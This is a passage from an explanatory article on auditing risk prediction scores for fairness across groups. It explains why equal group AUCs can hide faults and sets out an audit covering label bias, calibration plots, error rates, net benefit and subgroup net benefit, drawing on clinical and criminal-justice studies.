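An auditor who had only the arrest records would wrongly conclude both that the score ranks group B slightly less well and that it greatly overstates the group's risk. Uneven policing can also hide a real difference. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, Black defendants with a COMPAS score of 7 would offend less often than white defendants with the same score, even though their rearrest rates are nearly equal. PATTERN's general scale would then overstate Black men's risk by more than officially estimated.

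An AUC computed within a group or across groups cannot detect such a bias in the arrest records. Checking for this bias requires other evidence, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed.

The National Institute of Justice acknowledges that its data may be biased and that it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether a difference between groups is genuine. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on reconviction, but the institute could not say in its 2024 report when the data would be ready. This measure would exclude arrests that never led to a conviction, but it would still miss crimes that led to no arrest.

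## What to measure beside the group AUCs

Two groups can have equal AUCs even when a faulty score keeps everyone in one of them from being treated. Take the earlier example in which each score equals the person's true risk. Half of group A has a risk of 0.2 and half 0.6, while the risks in group B are 0.4 and 0.8. A clinic treats everyone who scores 0.5 or more. Now suppose a software fault lowers every score in group B by 0.35, to 0.05 and 0.45. Per 100 people in each group:

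| | Group A | Group B, correct scores | Group B, lowered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| People treated | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| TPR | 75% | 67% | 0% |
| FPR | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| PPV | 60% | 80% | none flagged |
| Positives expected from the scores | 40 | 60 | 25 |
| Actual positives | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Net benefit (defined below) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |

The fault doesn't change the order within group B, so the AUCs stay equal. An audit that takes these steps in order would find it:

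1. Name the decision and the threshold people will really use, which determines how much each kind of error matters.
2. Check the label, because outcomes recorded less reliably in one group distort everything that follows.
3. Plot calibration by group, to see whether the score overstates or understates anyone's risk.
4. Compute the TPR, FPR and PPV by group at the threshold, with confidence intervals, to see who bears the errors.
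5. Compute net benefit by group, to see whether acting on the score does more good than harm.
6. Compare the group AUCs, to see how well the score ranks people inside each group.

### The threshold and the label

The threshold should be based on the harms of false positives and false negatives. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that if a score is calibrated in every group and those harms are the same for everyone, the same threshold is best for every group. If a drug causes more side effects in one group, that group may need a higher threshold. A clinic with a fixed number of places may have to use a higher threshold than the harms alone would justify.

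Every later step compares scores with recorded outcomes, so none can reveal bias in the records. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, give prostate biopsies as an example of a fairly trustworthy label because a biopsy reliably identifies aggressive cancer, but they warn that unequal access to follow-up tests could still go unnoticed.

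When the label is doubtful, one option is to use measures that do not depend on it, such as the share of each group that the score flags. An unexplained difference between groups is a reason to investigate, but showing which group's share is right takes a better record of the outcome. Pfohl and colleagues (2022) recommend finding out how errors in the label arise and looking for a substitute outcome that is likely to be equally accurate in every group.

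### Calibration by group

A calibration plot has one point for each fifth or tenth of a group's members, ranked by score. The horizontal axis shows the average score in that part of the group, and the vertical axis shows the share who turned out positive. The score matches the observed risk where points lie on the diagonal and understates it where they lie above. Each group has its own set of points.

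In the example, group A's points lie on the diagonal and both of group B's lie 0.35 above it. In group B, 80% of the people who score 0.45 are positive, as are 40% of those who score 0.05. The plot shows that group B's scores are too low and by how much, which suggests adding 0.35 to each of them.

If a group is too small for a plot, you can compare its number of positives with the number the scores predict. Group B has 60 positives, but its lowered scores add up to only 25, a ratio of 2.4. In hospital data for the ADNEX ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, although its AUC was 0.91. The ratio can miss errors that cancel, as when scores are too high for some people and too low for others.

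Other summaries of calibration also leave out information. The expected calibration error averages the distances between stated and observed risk but ignores their direction, so two groups can have the same error even when the score overstates one group's risk and understates the other's. Significance tests cannot replace the plot either. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a test on a small sample can miss serious miscalibration, while a very large sample can make a trivial error significant. They cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome class, and say that comparing calibration between models often takes more.

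Neher and Wolfson (2026) also focus on calibration in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, but note that the right measure depends on how doctors will use the model. A calibrated score can still be useless within a group, like the earlier score that gave everyone their group's base rate. If the score did that here (0.4 in group A and 0.6 in group B), the clinic would treat all of group B and nobody in group A. The AUC of 0.5 in each group would reveal the problem, so the audit should include the group AUCs.

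### Errors at the threshold

The TPR and FPR have to be read together. After the fault, group B's FPR drops from 25% to zero, which would look like an improvement on its own. Van Calster and colleagues would report such rates only in pairs and descriptively, alongside better measures.

A difference in these rates does not prove that the score is faulty, since the rates for groups A and B differ even when the scores are correct. The rates are also imprecise in small groups. For a measured true positive rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92% with 20 positives and from about 74% to 85% with 200.

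### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the two kinds of error at the threshold in use:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of people, and t is the threshold risk. The last factor is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold of 0.5 it is 1, so with correct scores group B has a net benefit of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and group A has 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. With the lowered scores, nobody in group B is flagged, so its net benefit is 0.

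At the 10% threshold for ovarian surgery, the factor is 1/9. Of 894 women, ADNEX flagged 414 with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.44. Performing advanced surgery on everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The model was slightly better because it would spare 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation while missing 20 cancers, and at nine unnecessary operations to one missed cancer, sparing 296 women counts as much as finding about 33 cancers.

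Comparisons between groups need that comparison with treating everyone and treating nobody. In the example, the correct score improves on the best blanket policy by 0.10 in both groups, even though its net benefit is three times as large in group B (0.30) as in group A (0.10). The best blanket policy for group A is to treat nobody, which gives 0, while treating everyone in group B already gives 0.20. After the fault, using the score in group B is worse than treating everyone.

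Net benefit also shows whether a calibration error matters for the decision. If the fault lowered group B's scores by only 0.2, to 0.2 and 0.6, the clinic would treat the same people as before and the net benefit would stay at 0.30. The error would still appear on the calibration plot. It would mislead any patient who was told their score, and it could change decisions at another threshold. If people disagree about the threshold, a decision curve shows the net benefit at each one they consider reasonable, such as 5% to 40% for ADNEX.

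### Comparing benefit when the groups start unequal

The usual formula gives every group a net benefit of 0 when nobody gets treatment, even if one group has far more illness. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add each group's starting point:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − b + λ × net benefit,

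where b is the group's base rate and λ is how much the treatment helps a true positive, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). In the example, with a complete cure, groups A and B start at 0.60 and 0.40. The correct score brings both to 0.70, while the faulty one leaves group B at 0.40.

They tested the measure on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, using a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years. People with a risk of at least 15% would join a programme of diet and exercise, which they assumed cuts the risk by 58%. The table gives the subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people:

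| Group | Nobody joins | Model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The groups with the most diabetes benefited most from the model, which narrowed the gap between white and Asian people by 48 (95% interval 32 to 66). Leaving ethnicity out of the model made it understate risk for Asian people and reduced their gain from 55 to 23. Sending a random 5% of everyone to the programme also narrowed the gap, by 25, but only by making both groups worse off through false positives.

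When there are too few places for everyone above the best threshold, helping one group more can mean helping another less. In a second test, on lung cancer screening, the researchers limited scans to 3% of people and varied the thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. Among the best available combinations of thresholds, the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by up to 4.2 per 10,000, while the overall benefit varied by no more than 0.8 per 10,000. An AUC could not have shown how little favouring the most deprived fifth would reduce the overall benefit.

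Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues want developers to report subgroup net benefit routinely. This measure depends on an estimate of how well the treatment works (λ), which may differ between groups or be unknown. When nobody can estimate λ, a reasonable alternative is to compare the model's ordinary net benefit with that of treating everyone or treating no one.

### What the reviews recommend

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures of medical prediction models. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December, recommends four things as essential:

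- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for people with and without the outcome

They judged the measures by two standards. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that incorrect risk estimates cannot score better on average than the true risks. Second, it should either leave out the consequences of errors entirely or account for them correctly. Seventeen measures met both standards, 14 met one, and F1 met neither.

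Accuracy is not a proper measure at most medical thresholds, meaning that a model with incorrect risks can score higher than one with correct risks. Suppose some women have a 30% risk of cancer and the threshold is 10%. A model that gives them the correct risk flags them all and classifies 30% of them correctly, while a model that wrongly gives them a 5% risk flags none and classifies 70% correctly. Similarly, when Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its risk estimates improved and its AUC stayed the same, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell.

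Their objection to the partial AUC is more debatable. They argue that it brings in misclassification costs implicitly, since the tolerable FPR depends on the base rate and the TPR. That is a good reason not to use it for a medical decision with an agreed threshold, where net benefit is available. The objection is weaker when a user has a fixed limit on false alarms.

Matos and colleagues reviewed the literature on fairness measures from 2014 to 2024. Their 2025 preprint counted 62 measures in 41 studies, and the published version, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), counts 63 in 42. Only 19 of these measures were designed for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical usefulness.

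The preprint recommends comparing calibration whenever group AUCs are compared, and showing calibration plots and decision curves for each group. It advises against cross-group AUCs for now, because few researchers have studied how they behave in medicine. The last recommendation seems too strict for an audit of a shared waiting list, but it is a fair warning against using cross-group AUCs as a pass mark.

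Matos and colleagues also point out that a gap of 0.10 between two groups' AUCs may have very different consequences at 0.90 and 0.80 than at 0.70 and 0.60. They would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group than require equality. A minimum is the better goal, because differences in case mix alone can make an accurate score's AUCs unequal.

A model that stays in use needs more than one audit. The review describes a study by Davis and colleagues that followed models that predict surgical complications at US veterans' hospitals from 2014 to 2023. For the pneumonia model, the gap in accuracy between Black and white patients grew over time.

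### Training a score to have equal AUCs

Some researchers include the AUC gap in the training objective. This is difficult because an AUC changes only when two cases swap places in the ranking, while most training methods improve a model through small, smooth adjustments. Developers therefore train on a smooth approximation of the AUC. Liu and colleagues note that this approximation can differ considerably from the real ranking.

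The 2022 study by Pfohl and colleagues tested whether such training helps patients. They used American insurance records to predict heart attacks, strokes and fatal heart disease within ten years. The patients were 40 to 75 years old and had no history of cardiovascular disease or of taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. US guidelines use risks of 7.5% and 20% as thresholds when advising on statins, so the researchers measured net benefit at both. They compared four approaches:

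- ordinary training on everyone together
- a separate model for each group
- training with a penalty for differences between each group's AUC and the overall AUC
- training that gives more weight to groups with low AUCs, in order to raise the lowest one

They also tried versions of the last two that used log loss, which measures how wrong the predicted risks are, instead of the AUC. They defined the groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, by combinations of these, and by illnesses such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease.

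A single model trained in the ordinary way on everyone's data typically gave every group its highest AUC. Separate models for each group came close in some cases, especially for large groups. Models trained to equalize performance across groups or to improve the worst group's performance did not raise any group's AUC, even the worst-served group's, and typically lowered AUCs substantially. Training directly to raise the lowest AUC did the least damage.

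Some of the alternatives had better calibration and slightly higher net benefit for some groups, but the higher net benefit came from better-calibrated risks rather than better ranking. When the researchers adjusted each model's threshold to correct for its miscalibration, no alternative had a higher net benefit than ordinary training for any group.

Another experiment penalised differences between groups in the TPR and FPR. As the penalty grew, the AUC fell in every racial and ethnic group. A strong penalty pushed everyone's predicted risk towards the average, which made the groups' error rates similar but clearly reduced net benefit. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of that loss, but the error rates then differed between groups at least as much as under ordinary training.

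These results support ordinary training followed by recalibration where a group needs it. But they come from one disease and one insurance database, and Pfohl and colleagues assumed that the records were equally accurate for every group and that there was no limit on treatment. The first assumption may fail for people with poor access to care, because insurance records contain only diagnosed illnesses. The researchers also point out that a calibrated model can still predict poorly for some groups, and that their measures do not count the benefit a better model would have brought.

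Later work has mostly strengthened the case for checking calibration separately. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compared ordinary training with two methods meant to make a comment filter fairer. Both reduced the filter's tendency to score harmless comments about eight identities above toxic comments about other things, but they also lowered the overall AUC and made the filter worse at ranking toxic comments about those identities above harmless ones on other subjects. An audit based on the improved AUCs alone would have missed that one of the methods, reweighting the training data, raised the extra calibration error for comments mentioning Black or white people to about 0.23, roughly three times its level under ordinary training.

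Ordinary training does not guarantee calibration either. In the same study, the ordinary model was well calibrated for other comments but significantly miscalibrated for all eight identities. Including group membership in the model can help. In simulations from 2025, Pfohl and colleagues found that models with this information were calibrated in every group, however the groups differed. For intensive-care patients, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* found that neither adding data nor recalibrating was enough alone, and that combining them improved results for groups the most.

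Researchers are still developing methods that constrain AUCs. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) requires every within-group and cross-group AUC to be close to the overall AUC. It also aims to keep the overall AUC high, because a score whose AUCs are all 0.5 would otherwise pass. In the opening example, the correct scores have an overall AUC of 0.75 but cross-group AUCs of 0.56 and 0.89, so a score equal to each person's true risk would fail a tight version of this rule.

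### When equal AUCs are a sensible target

Equal AUCs make more sense as a goal when people use a score only to rank members of the same group. Suppose each of two schools has 50 places in a tutoring programme and offers them to its pupils with the highest predicted risk of failing. If groups A and B were the two schools, the fault that lowered group B's scores by 0.35 would not change who got a place, because nobody compares pupils from different schools. But a lower AUC in one school would mean the score was worse at finding the pupils there who needed help.

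Even then, the schools should check how many of the pupils who need help get one of the 50 places, because the AUC also depends on how the model ranks pupils far from the cut-off. If the pupils at one school differ little in their true risk, its AUC may be lower however good the model is.

A gap is also more worrying when the input contains enough information to classify every case correctly, as in the template sentences for the toxicity filter. If experts can reliably tell from a photograph whether a part is cracked, differences in true risk cannot justify a low AUC for one factory's parts. The developers should aim for a high AUC for every factory, which would close the gap without making the better results worse.
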